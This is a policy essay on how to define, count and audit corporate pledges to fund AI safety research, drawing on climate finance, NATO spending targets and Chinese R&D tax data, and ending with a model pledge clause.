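A company can meet a pledge of any size with ordinary AI spending unless a rule excludes it. The rule could be a closed list of research topics, a test of each project's purpose, a test of whether the work would happen without the pledge, a duty to publish, or a ban on counting money that goes to organizations that sell AI. Contributors could get around any of these rules, but some loopholes are much easier to close than others.

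### A closed list of topics

Under a closed list, money counts if and only if it funds a listed research topic. Anyone can check a project against the list without guessing at the contributor's motives. The topics in the 2026 Singapore Consensus would make a reasonable first draft of the list.

The EU has tried this with climate spending in its pandemic recovery fund, which required each country to devote at least 37 per cent of its allocation to climate action. The European Court of Auditors' *Green transition* (2024) explains that EU law listed 181 types of spending and set whether 0, 40 or 100 per cent of each counted as climate spending. Governments proposed a type for each project, and the European Commission checked their choices. By February 2024, governments had counted €275 billion, or 42.5 per cent of the money, as climate spending in their plans.

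The auditors found that this total may be at least €34.5 billion too high, according to AJOT, a transport trade journal. Croatia had put a computer system for its water supply in a 40 per cent category, though the auditors thought it should have been in the zero category. Slovakia had counted the salaries of the staff who managed the fund. So even with a closed list, a contributor can relabel a project by choosing a generous category. For example, an AI company could file work on making its chatbot more accurate under "reliability".

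This would be harder if an outside body matched projects to topics and each topic came with examples of what it excludes. The list of topics would also need regular updates. A list written in 2022 would probably have left out AI control, since the paper that set out the idea appeared only in December 2023. But additions should apply only to future projects, or a contributor short of its target will lobby to have last year's work added.

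### A purpose test with fixed percentages

A purpose test is better suited to projects with several aims. A project would count in full if its main purpose is to reduce harm from AI, at a fixed percentage if that is one of several purposes, and not at all otherwise. Climate donors pick the most generous percentage, and requiring all contributors to use the same published one would prevent this.

A shared percentage can still be badly wrong. The EU used shared percentages in its 2014–2020 budget too, and the European Court of Auditors found them "not always realistic". The Commission had counted 26 per cent of farm funding as climate spending, and this amount made up about half of the EU's climate total, although farm emissions had not fallen since 2010. The auditors thought the farm figure was almost €60 billion too high. Because the category was so large, one poor percentage distorted the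 total more than dozens of odd projects could have.

Companies could also attach a small safety study to a large training run, as a donor can add a drought study to a large programme to raise its tag. The best defence is to use percentages only for small projects, say those below $1 million, and to count only separately budgeted safety work in larger ones. Auditors could set the percentage from a sample. If safety work made up an average of 15 per cent of the cost of 50 mixed projects, they would set the percentage at 15.

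### Would the work happen anyway?

The counterfactual test asks whether the contributor would have paid for the work without a safety aim. The case for asking is that some safety work pays for itself. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays for it in fines or lost reputation. Each agency's cost per unit of sales is

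c = a + b/n^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is how much the remaining errors cost, and β is how quickly more data reduces them. The AI company first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each agency over fees. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

In Tsoy's model, fewer errors lower an agency's costs and help it take business from rivals, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The AI company may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The model excludes catastrophic risks but covers toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct. It suggests that a pledge should give firms little credit for reducing these problems in their own products, though extra spending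 by the AI company could still be additional.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory research because the costs are fixed and upfront, while many of the benefits go to others. Suppose a study costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to the company that does it and $3 million to each of four rivals. It is worth $16 million to the industry, but no company would pay for it alone. Ideally, a pledge would fund studies like this.

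Unfortunately, only a company's own employees know what it would have done without the pledge. A manager can write in every project file that the work would otherwise have stopped, or drop a project from the budget and restore it under the pledge. The test also gives the least credit to companies that already fund safety research out of conviction.

Outsiders can judge a company's incentives to do each type of research more easily than they can judge its intentions, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) attempts roughly this kind of analysis of incentives. A pledge could use such judgments to set standing exclusions for work that the law requires, work that a company needs to release or run a product, and anything it sells. These exclusions will sometimes be unfair, but an auditor can apply them without judging the company's intentions.

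### A duty to publish

A publication test avoids most of these judgments. The most developed version is in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) by the AI Futures Project, the group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The group was proposing a law to slow the development of the most capable models, not a spending pledge. It credits the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the idea.

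Each leading AI company would have to use a minimum share of its compute for "transparent" safety research or donate that share to outside AI safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent and later rise to about 25 per cent. In the full scheme, at least 70 per cent of compute would also go to serving outside customers, leaving at most about 5 per cent for everything else.

The AI Futures Project thinks regulators could not reliably separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about the work than regulators do and most projects will mix the two. Under its proposal, auditors would mainly check that a company publishes everything it does with the compute covered by the proposal. A company could still use that compute to find a better training method, but it would bear the full cost and share the method with all its competitors, so it would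 do better to use compute whose results it can keep secret.

The rules would work as follows:

1. The minimum starts low enough that little harm follows even if companies in effect spend all of it on capability research.
2. Companies publish the results of every project that uses this compute. They also publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed beforehand, such as code that would reveal how a model is built.
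3. Safety researchers can ask outside auditors for further redactions, case by case. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any capability progress becomes public.
4. The regulator adjusts the rules until the compute produces safety progress without much capability progress, and then raises the minimum.

The AI Futures Project has doubts about its own scheme. If companies must publish all their code, they may keep their newest models and methods out of safety experiments to prevent leaks, and research on older systems may be less useful. Redactions reduce that problem but bring back some of the judgments the scheme was meant to avoid, since an auditor must decide what a company may hide. The group also doesn't expect publication to stop capability gains altogether. In its projections, it assumes that the 25 per cent spent on safety research advances capabilities as much as another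 5 per cent of capability research would.

The incentive also depends on how much a company gains from secrecy. A company that already gives its models away loses little by publishing a better training method. A chipmaker such as Nvidia may even profit if all its customers build better models. Universities publish most of their work anyway, so the test doesn't show whether their research concerns safety. In all these cases, the test needs to be combined with a topic list. Some safety findings, such as a reliable way to get past a filter for biological weapons, are dangerous to publish, so an auditor would have to review them in private.

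The AI Futures Project calls an audited minimum a "competitive" alternative. A company could keep its research secret, but auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its leading models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum based on those gains.

Gan gives a reason to think the estimate would be worth the effort. In one version of Gan's model, a regulator that fixes compute shares without knowing how safety research works can end up with 5.9 percentage points more catastrophe risk than a fully informed one. Knowing beforehand whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that extra risk, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. But the model assumes that regulators could learn this perfectly and at no cost, whereas real auditors would be guessing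 at the commercial value of unfinished research.

### Money for bodies that do not sell AI

A recipient test would count only money that goes to universities, nonprofits, public institutes and other bodies that do not sell AI. An auditor can check this from bank transfers and a company register. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives the main reason for such a test, which is that commercial incentives may keep AI companies from studying or publicising findings that could hurt their products. One of its examples is Character.ai, which faces lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. The lawsuits do not show that the company suppressed any research, but an outside researcher would have less to lose by publishing a damaging result.

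Contributors could easily exploit a carelessly written test. OpenAI could give money to the OpenAI Foundation, which sells no AI itself but controls the company that does. Another company could give a university $10 million on condition that it spend $6 million on the company's own computing service. A third could fund research but reserve the right to block its publication. The test should therefore exclude recipients connected to the contributor, subtract money that must return to the contributor (leaving $4 million in the university example), and require that recipients be free to publish.

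Even then, it would exclude all research inside AI companies, including experiments that need their unreleased models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that different institutions suit different work and suggests that universities may be particularly good at interpretability. Counting only one kind of institution would be odd, so this rule works better if it requires a minimum share of the money, rather than all of it, to go to researchers outside the companies.

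### The rules and the six test cases

The table applies each rule on its own to the six test cases. It assumes that the topic list covers only research, that mixed projects count at 40 per cent, and that companies do the work themselves except at the public computing centre.

| Test case | Topic list | Purpose test | Counterfactual test | Publication test | Recipient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
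| Feedback training for a chatbot, $50 million | Only the study of flattery | $20 million | Perhaps the study of flattery | Only what the company publishes | No |
| Interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if published | No |
| Pre-release testing required by law | Only new tests | Yes | No | Only published tests | No |
| Misuse filter, $5 million to design and $50 million a year to run | $5 million | $55 million in the first year | Unclear | The design, with redactions | No |
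| Cyberdefence product | No | 40% | No | No | No, unless discounts to customers count |
| Public computing centre, $200 million | Only safety projects | $80 million | No | Nearly all | $200 million |

The purpose test counts too much of the spending on the filter, because it includes the cost of running the filter. The publication and recipient tests count too much of the spending on the computing centre. University researchers publish their work and do not sell AI, so even their image generators would pass both tests. The counterfactual test counts too little of the spending on legally required testing, because it excludes the cost of inventing a new test when the old one stops working.

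Combining these rules works better. The topic list could determine which research is eligible, the standing exclusions could remove products and routine compliance, and the duty to publish could discourage capability work disguised as safety research. The pledge would then count the study of flattery, published interpretability research, new safety tests and the $5 million spent on designing the filter. It would exclude the cyberdefence product and count only the safety projects' share of the computing centre, which would be $20 million if they used 10 per cent of its time.

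The combined rules work least well for interpretability research. They would count a published study toward a safety pledge even if it mostly helped engineers make models faster. Researchers should be able to publish a new test's method but keep its questions secret, since the test is of little use once companies have trained their models on them.

### Checking the reports

A contributor should publish a list of projects showing the recipient, topic, amount paid and safety share of each, with a link to the results. Climate donors often omit the equivalent climate share, which is why nobody outside France can reconstruct France's figure for the institute near Casablanca. For compute, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for standards that different companies and countries could apply consistently. It also recommends that the standards adapt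 as the technology changes, which is a reason to put the details in an annex that can be changed without reopening the pledge.

The amounts counted should be actual payments. The EU calculated its climate total for the recovery fund from the costs governments estimated in their plans. The fund pays countries for reaching agreed milestones, and the European Court of Auditors found no reporting on what those countries actually spent on climate action.

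An auditor also needs to see more than the published list. The AI Futures Project wants outside auditors to have about as much access as a privileged employee has. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but commenters on the AI Futures Project proposal pointed out that a company can withdraw such access when an audit becomes inconvenient. A voluntary pledge cannot create the legal right of entry that bank examiners have, but it can include a contract with the auditor for the full period of the pledge.

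On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes the weakness of negotiated access. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify in advance each piece of information it wanted to publish, and the companies could redact their answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. The employee would prefer companies to make nearly all their research public, but accepts that this would destroy valuable trade secrets and much of the US lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system based on outside audits.

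Auditors cannot read every project file, so software could help them choose which ones to check. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* describes how its team searched the grant databases of 13 public funding bodies for AI research. A project counted if its summary contained one unmistakable term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which can also refer to a brain. To build the list of terms, the team started with two existing lists, used a language model to find words that researchers use in similar ways, and removed those that were too vague.

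By this method, funding for AI-related research rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Some databases did not cover the early years, but among agencies with continuous data, funding still rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. The figures include projects that merely use AI in another field, such as medicine.

The OECD's *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* calls the method a prototype for tracking other research topics. For AI safety, "reward hacking" might be unmistakable, while "alignment" would be ambiguous because geneticists align DNA sequences. If project records are confidential, a funding body can run the OECD's program itself and share only the results. AI companies could do the same, though an auditor would have to check that they ran it on all their projects.

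Such a search works best before contributors have a reason to game it. Once money depends on certain words, applicants will use them. A trained classifier is harder to fool than a list of terms, but it is less accurate on mixed projects. Borst and colleagues' climate classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, it scored 94 for projects with no adaptation aim, 87 for those with adaptation as the main aim, and only 60 for those with it as a secondary aim.

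The OECD's *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* describes a newer classifier, trained on researchers' own judgments of which goals their work serves. It can show that one project serves several goals, but if researchers overstate their work's relevance, the classifier will too. Auditors should therefore use these tools to pick out suspicious projects and then read the files, rather than turn a classifier's output directly into a spending total.

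### Keeping cash, gifts in kind and other AI spending apart

Hartzell and Moore (2025), in *Optimising Climate Finance*, a briefing for the climate think tank E3G, suggest dividing each country's climate pledge into three tiers. The first is a core in grant equivalents, which shows how much of its own budget a government is giving. The second is a target for all public climate finance, including loans, equity and guarantees at face value. The third is a strategy for actions that help money flow, such as financial regulation or development bank reform. They accept that not all of these actions can be quantified.

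For Britain, the first tier would contain its climate aid budget and perhaps revenue from new levies. The second would add the full value of investments by its development finance institution and export credit agency. Hartzell and Moore want the first tier stated clearly so that growth in the second cannot hide a lack of grants. Grants appear in both tiers, so adding the tiers together would count them twice.

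Their checklist for a good pledge also includes a period of at least five years and a clear account of how a government treats money that goes through development banks. They want the target for adaptation to be a sum, not a percentage of all climate finance, since a government could meet a percentage target by spending less on cutting emissions. Hartzell's *Climate Finance Commitments Tracker*, a joint project with NRDC, applies some of these criteria and shows each country's previous pledge beside its new one. A similar tracker for AI safety would make it easy to see when a company announces the same money again.

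For AI safety, the tiers should not overlap. The core would be new cash for eligible research. A second line would show compute and other in-kind support, valued at what it costs the giver, and a third would show wider AI spending. Applied to the invented $1,000 million government pledge, with the existing budget of the safety institute shown separately, this gives the following result:

| Line | Amount |
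|---|---|
| New cash for safety research | $150 million |
| In-kind support for safety research, at cost | $140 million |
| Existing safety research | $150 million |
| Wider AI spending | $410 million |
| Total | $850 million |

The missing $150 million is the difference between the donated compute's list price and its cost. The government's report should only cross-reference this compute, because the company paid for it.

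The third line can be much larger than the others. The EU had a target of €20 billion a year in AI investment by 2030. According to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, a broad new method puts the 2023 figure at about €257 billion, with skills making up 41 per cent and research and development only 13 per cent. Research and development alone, at about €33 billion, was enough to meet the target, but the broad definition raised the total from less than twice the target to almost 13 times the target. If a safety pledge allowed contributors to add wider AI spending to the core, a similar change of definition could hide a fall in safety research.

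### A model clause

The clause below is for an AI company, and its amounts and dates are only examples. It combines a fixed sum with a percentage of the company's total expenses, so the pledge grows with the company. The company cannot shrink the pledge by redefining its research budget or moving costs between departments, because neither changes total expenses.

1. What counts? Each year from 2027 to 2031, the company will spend at least $100 million in new cash, or 1 per cent of the total expenses in its audited accounts if that is more, on research into the topics in Annex A. Work that the law requires, work needed to release or run a product, and anything the company sells do not count, but research into new safety tests does. In a mixed project, only safety research with its own budget line counts. Researchers must publish their results and code within a year of finishing, unless the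 auditor approves a redaction or delay.
2. Whose money? The company counts only its own money, after subtracting tax relief, other contributors' money and anything recipients must spend on its products. At least half must go to bodies that do not sell AI, that the company does not control and that are free to publish.
3. Above what baseline? Only spending above the company's yearly average for 2024–2026, adjusted for inflation, counts. The auditor calculates that average by applying the same rules to the company's earlier projects.
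4. Valued how? Cash, including researchers' salaries, counts when the company pays it. The company reports compute and other in-kind support on a second line, at cost and only to the extent that researchers used it. It reports wider AI spending on a third line and does not add the lines together.
5. Checked by whom? The company publishes its list of projects by 31 March each year. An independent panel appoints the auditor, who has access to project files and compute logs for the full five years and publishes any corrections. The panel may revise Annex A once a year, for future projects only.

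## How far the climate comparison holds

The model clause assumes that lessons from climate finance carry over to AI safety. That argument has three premises:

1. Loose accounting weakened the climate pledge.
2. The same pressures would act on pledges to fund AI safety research.
3. A strict definition would help.

The climate record supports the first premise fairly well. The other two rest more on analogy, because no AI safety pledge has run for long enough under clear rules to test them.

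### What loose accounting cost the climate pledge

Two months after the Copenhagen conference, *Copenhagen's climate finance promise* (Roberts, Stadelmann and Huq, 2010) raised six questions about the promise's wording and warned that any one of them could damage the trust the money was meant to build. Many observers think this happened. Igor Shishlov, a climate finance consultant, told Gabbatiss and colleagues that the lack of clarity contributes to an "erosion of trust" between developed and developing countries, and Grist also reports that the pledge's shortcomings eroded trust.

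But donors missed the 2020 deadline even by their own count, which could explain much of the distrust. In Truthout's *Wealthy nations finally meet $100B climate aid promise*, Joe Thwaites says developed countries lost the moral high ground by missing it. Isatou Camara, a negotiator from the Gambia, complained to Grist that rich countries lacked the political will to keep the promise, which is a complaint more about money than about how it is counted.

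The two causes are hard to separate, but the accounting did make the damage harder to repair. When the official total finally passed $100 billion, the researcher Romain Weikmans told Gabbatiss and colleagues that without a common definition nobody could tell whether donors had met the goal. Donors could gain little trust from a figure that recipients did not accept.

Counting loans at face value may also have encouraged donors to lend. Gurresø and Jackson report that loans grew from 52 per cent of climate finance in 2013 to 67 per cent in 2021, which is consistent with donors responding to that rule. But the growth of development banks, which mostly lend, would also have raised the share, and nobody knows what donors would have done if only grant equivalents had counted.

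A single total can also hide where the money goes. According to the OECD, the official total rose by $20.8 billion between 2022 and 2024, while finance for low-income countries fell from $11.1 billion to $9.6 billion. Adaptation's share fell from a third in 2020 to a quarter in 2024. Separate targets for low-income countries and for adaptation might have prevented these declines, but a strict definition of climate finance would not have.

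### The case for leaving the pledge vague

The 2015 Brookings commentary *Just cynical manipulation* harshly criticizes the Copenhagen pledge but accepts that it helped persuade nearly all poor countries to sign an accord they had not drafted and did not want. If negotiators had needed to settle first whether loans, private investment and gas projects counted toward the pledge, they might never have agreed on a number.

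In *Definitions and accounting of climate finance*, Shishlov and Censkowsky (2022) argue more generally for some "constructive ambiguity". They doubt that governments can settle every dispute by consensus. They also warn that trying could lower ambition, because a definition acceptable to everyone might include activities that conflict with climate science. As one alternative, they suggest that smaller groups of countries agree on counting methods in side deals.

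Climate finance also grew under the vague pledge. The official total rose by 47 per cent between 2018 and 2022, and Oxfam's much stricter estimates rose about as fast, from $19–22.5 billion a year in 2017–2018 to $28–35 billion in 2022. Loose accounting therefore seems to have inflated the reported level of climate finance more than its reported growth over those years. Neither series shows that the pledge caused the increase, since donors might have spent more without it.

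The need for agreement explains why negotiators left the definition open in December 2009, but not why it was still open 15 years later, when governments set the $300 billion goal. Donors knew what was missing by April 2011, when they adopted the OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Good Pledging Practice* (2011), under which donors should state the baseline and terms of the finance when they make a pledge, and any joint pledge should be the sum of individual ones. The $100 billion goal had none of these features. But the recommendation is not binding, and it applies only to future pledges.

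Donors agreed on a common counting method in September 2015, but Brookings criticises them for leaving recipients out. It also points out that a better method could make the total rise without any extra effort.

Loose accounting made it harder to hold donors to their climate pledge. There is much less evidence that it reduced how much money developing countries received.

### Chinese firms and the research tax cut

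There is little direct evidence of how companies would account for AI safety pledges. A year after making its compute pledge, OpenAI described the pledge's purpose more broadly, but that is one case. Chinese tax returns offer better evidence of what firms do when a label earns them a reward.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that taxes the profits of "high-tech" firms at 15 per cent, compared with an ordinary rate of 33 per cent until 2008 and 25 per cent afterwards. To qualify, a firm has to spend a minimum share of its revenue on research. Since 2008 the minimum has been 6 per cent for small firms, 4 per cent for medium firms and 3 per cent for large firms.

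Suppose a large firm has revenue of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and a research budget of 7 million. It needs a research budget of 9 million to qualify for a tax cut worth 3 million. The firm can spend another 2 million on its laboratory or relabel 2 million of office costs as research.

Chen and colleagues found that firms relabeled other expenses as research but also did more real research. Many reported research spending at or just above the minimum. Chinese accounting rules treat research as a type of administrative expense, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds. Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 per cent of reported research was relabeled.

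That percentage comes from a model fitted to the tax data, and applying it to AI safety would be a mistake. A large tax cut is a stronger reward than good publicity. But Chinese firms had to pass a special audit to qualify, while most AI safety pledges come with no audit. Calling a training experiment "safety" is also easier to defend than calling office costs "research".

China's tax authority keeps records of invoices between firms, which makes it hard to invent a purchase. But an invoice proves only that a firm spent the money, not what the money was for, and the same is true of an AI company's cloud bills.

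An auditor of AI safety pledges could use the same method. If several companies promised 10 per cent of their research budgets to safety and most reported just over 10 per cent, the auditor could check whether spending on other research had fallen by a similar amount. Clustering just above the target would prove little by itself, because a company that honestly aims for a target often lands close to it.

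### NATO's loosely defined 1.5 per cent

Governments also label spending loosely when the reward is prestige. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO members promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence by 2035, up to 1.5 percentage points of which could go to "defence- and security-related" investments. In a policy brief for a Brussels research centre, Perot (2025) calls the 1.5-point portion essentially creative accounting to reach a number that would please President Trump.

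| | Core defence | Related spending |
|---|---|---|
| Target | At least 3.5% of GDP | Up to 1.5% of GDP |
| What counts | A detailed, agreed definition | Broad purposes, such as resilience and innovation |
| Yearly plans for reaching the target | Required | Apparently not required |
| Members expected to meet it in 2026 | 5 | 17 |

NATO's definition of core spending specifies how to count borderline cases. Police forces count only in proportion to the personnel who have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad under military command. The military part of a shared airfield counts only if a government can identify or estimate its cost. But the summit declaration gave no definitions, list of eligible categories or reporting standards for the related spending, as the Atlantic Council notes in *NATO’s spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting*.

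The last row of the table comes from NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026). Seventeen members could reach the 1.5 per cent target nine years early, perhaps with little new spending. This does not prove that anyone relabeled spending, since 1.5 per cent is a lower target and governments already spent a lot on infrastructure.

Italian officials reportedly considered counting a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily as NATO spending. *Italy disavows plan to count massive Sicily bridge as NATO spending* (Kington, 2025) reports that the investment bank Equita thought the bridge could provide 0.2 per cent of GDP a year at the peak of construction, more than an eighth of the 1.5 per cent. Italy promised not to count it after the US ambassador to NATO objected to including bridges without strategic military value.

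Even people who want clearer rules may propose lenient ones. The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* recommends a goal that is "neither unattainable nor already met", but it would also count private spending, including what companies spend on cybersecurity that the law already requires. A government could then meet part of its pledge with money that electricity companies had to spend anyway. An AI safety pledge would have the same fault if a government could count the tests that the law requires of AI companies.

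The Chinese and NATO cases suggest that the pressure to relabel also exists outside climate finance, but we can still only guess how strongly it would affect AI companies.

### Where AI safety differs from climate finance

Recipients of climate finance can contest the figures. India's finance ministry published its own estimate, and CarbonCopy reports that members of the UNFCCC's finance committee used the gap between estimates to argue against an objection from the United States and Australia. Recipients have not been able to impose a definition, but they have kept the dispute going for more than a decade.

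Nobody has that role for AI safety research. The research is meant to benefit the general public, which has no delegation to represent it. Universities that receive grants from a company have good reason not to offend it, and they cannot see what it spends on its own research.

The dispute over the Sicilian bridge suggests that other contributors could do some of this checking. The United States objected because it wants its allies to pay more for defence. If several AI companies signed the same pledge, each would have a reason to expose a rival that padded its figures, although a company that was padding its own figures would probably keep quiet.

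Much of the money for AI safety also stays inside the company that reports it. The recipient of a grant from a foreign government can record it too, but when an AI company moves ten researchers from one project to another, the only records are the company's own.

AI budgets also grow too fast for an old baseline to be of much use. Rich countries' development finance rose by only 16 per cent between 2009 and 2018, while Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure at about 90 times its 2023 rate. If a company always gave 2 per cent of its budget to safety research and that budget grew from $1 billion to $4 billion in a year, its safety spending would rise from $20 million to $80 million. The extra $60 million would count as additional against the old baseline, even though the company's priorities had not changed.

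These differences make inflated figures more likely for AI safety than for climate finance. But the problem is easier to fix for AI safety, because an AI company can adopt a strict definition for its own pledge whenever it likes, while a UN definition of climate finance needs the consent of nearly 200 governments, including oil exporters.

### Would a strict definition help?

A strict definition can make figures easier to compare, but it does not increase funding. NATO has published military spending on a common definition since 1963, and spending by its European members and Canada rose from 1.4 per cent of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3 per cent in 2025. Russia's attacks on Ukraine are a more likely cause of that increase than the definition. Aid also has an agreed definition, and the OECD says recent reforms have made the measure more transparent. Even so, the members of its donor committee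 would have given $200 billion more in 2023 if all of them had accepted and met the 0.7 per cent target.

A definition also needs enforcement, which may be practical in AI. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a tax cut with a threshold can work better than an ordinary research tax credit where firms often relabel other spending as research, because inspectors can concentrate on fewer firms. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a small team of auditors could examine each company closely.

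Critics could object that strict rules deter pledges, and NATO's Hague summit gives them some support. Spain's prime minister insisted that Spain was exempt from the new targets, while NATO's secretary general said there were no opt-outs. Perot explains that the declaration let both be right. The English text uses "Allies commit" instead of the usual "we commit", and "Allies" could mean only some members. The French text uses "les Alliés", which means all of them. Perot thinks this was probably deliberate. Six countries, including France and Britain, also opposed a fixed yearly increase, according to press reports that Perot cites.

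Similarly, an AI company might promise $500 million for "safe AI" and spend $50 million of it on real safety research, but promise nothing if only the $50 million would count. The strict rule would then cost the field $50 million.

That risk is smaller if the company can report its wider spending on a separate line, as in the tiers that Hartzell and Moore propose for climate finance. Strict rules may also attract some contributors. Gurresø and Jackson cite research suggesting that aid donors care about their reputation among other donors. If AI companies do too, a company that spends $50 million on real safety research should prefer rules that distinguish it from one that spends $5 million. This argument is weaker for companies that do little safety work.

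A definition could also confine a young field to its existing topics. A topic list from 2022 would have excluded research on AI control. NATO's core definition of defence spending has been able to include space and cyber commands because it covers whatever the armed forces need, not a list of weapons. AI safety research has no single institution comparable to the armed forces, so its definition probably does need a list of topics.

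The yearly revision in the model clause solves only part of the problem, since researchers may still choose listed topics simply because the money is there. A pledge could reserve perhaps a tenth of its money for unlisted work that an independent panel approves. The list could also become too long, because everyone with a say may want their own work on it. Shishlov and Censkowsky make the same point about climate finance.

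The hardest objection to answer is that a spending pledge rewards spending rather than results. Perot thinks that under a different US president, NATO would probably have avoided a new overall spending figure and focused on the military capabilities each country must provide. A government can order a set number of air defence systems, but nobody can promise to discover a reliable way to detect deception in AI models by 2029. NATO's definition of defence spending also counts military research that never produces equipment. A safety pledge should count honest experiments that fail, or companies will fund only research with predictable results.

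Accurate spending figures also help people judge results. Chen and colleagues conclude that research by Chinese firms seemed to bring low returns only because some of the reported spending was not research. If a company spent $24 million of its $100 million for "safety research" on product development, anyone who compared the findings with the full $100 million would underrate the research that the other $76 million paid for.
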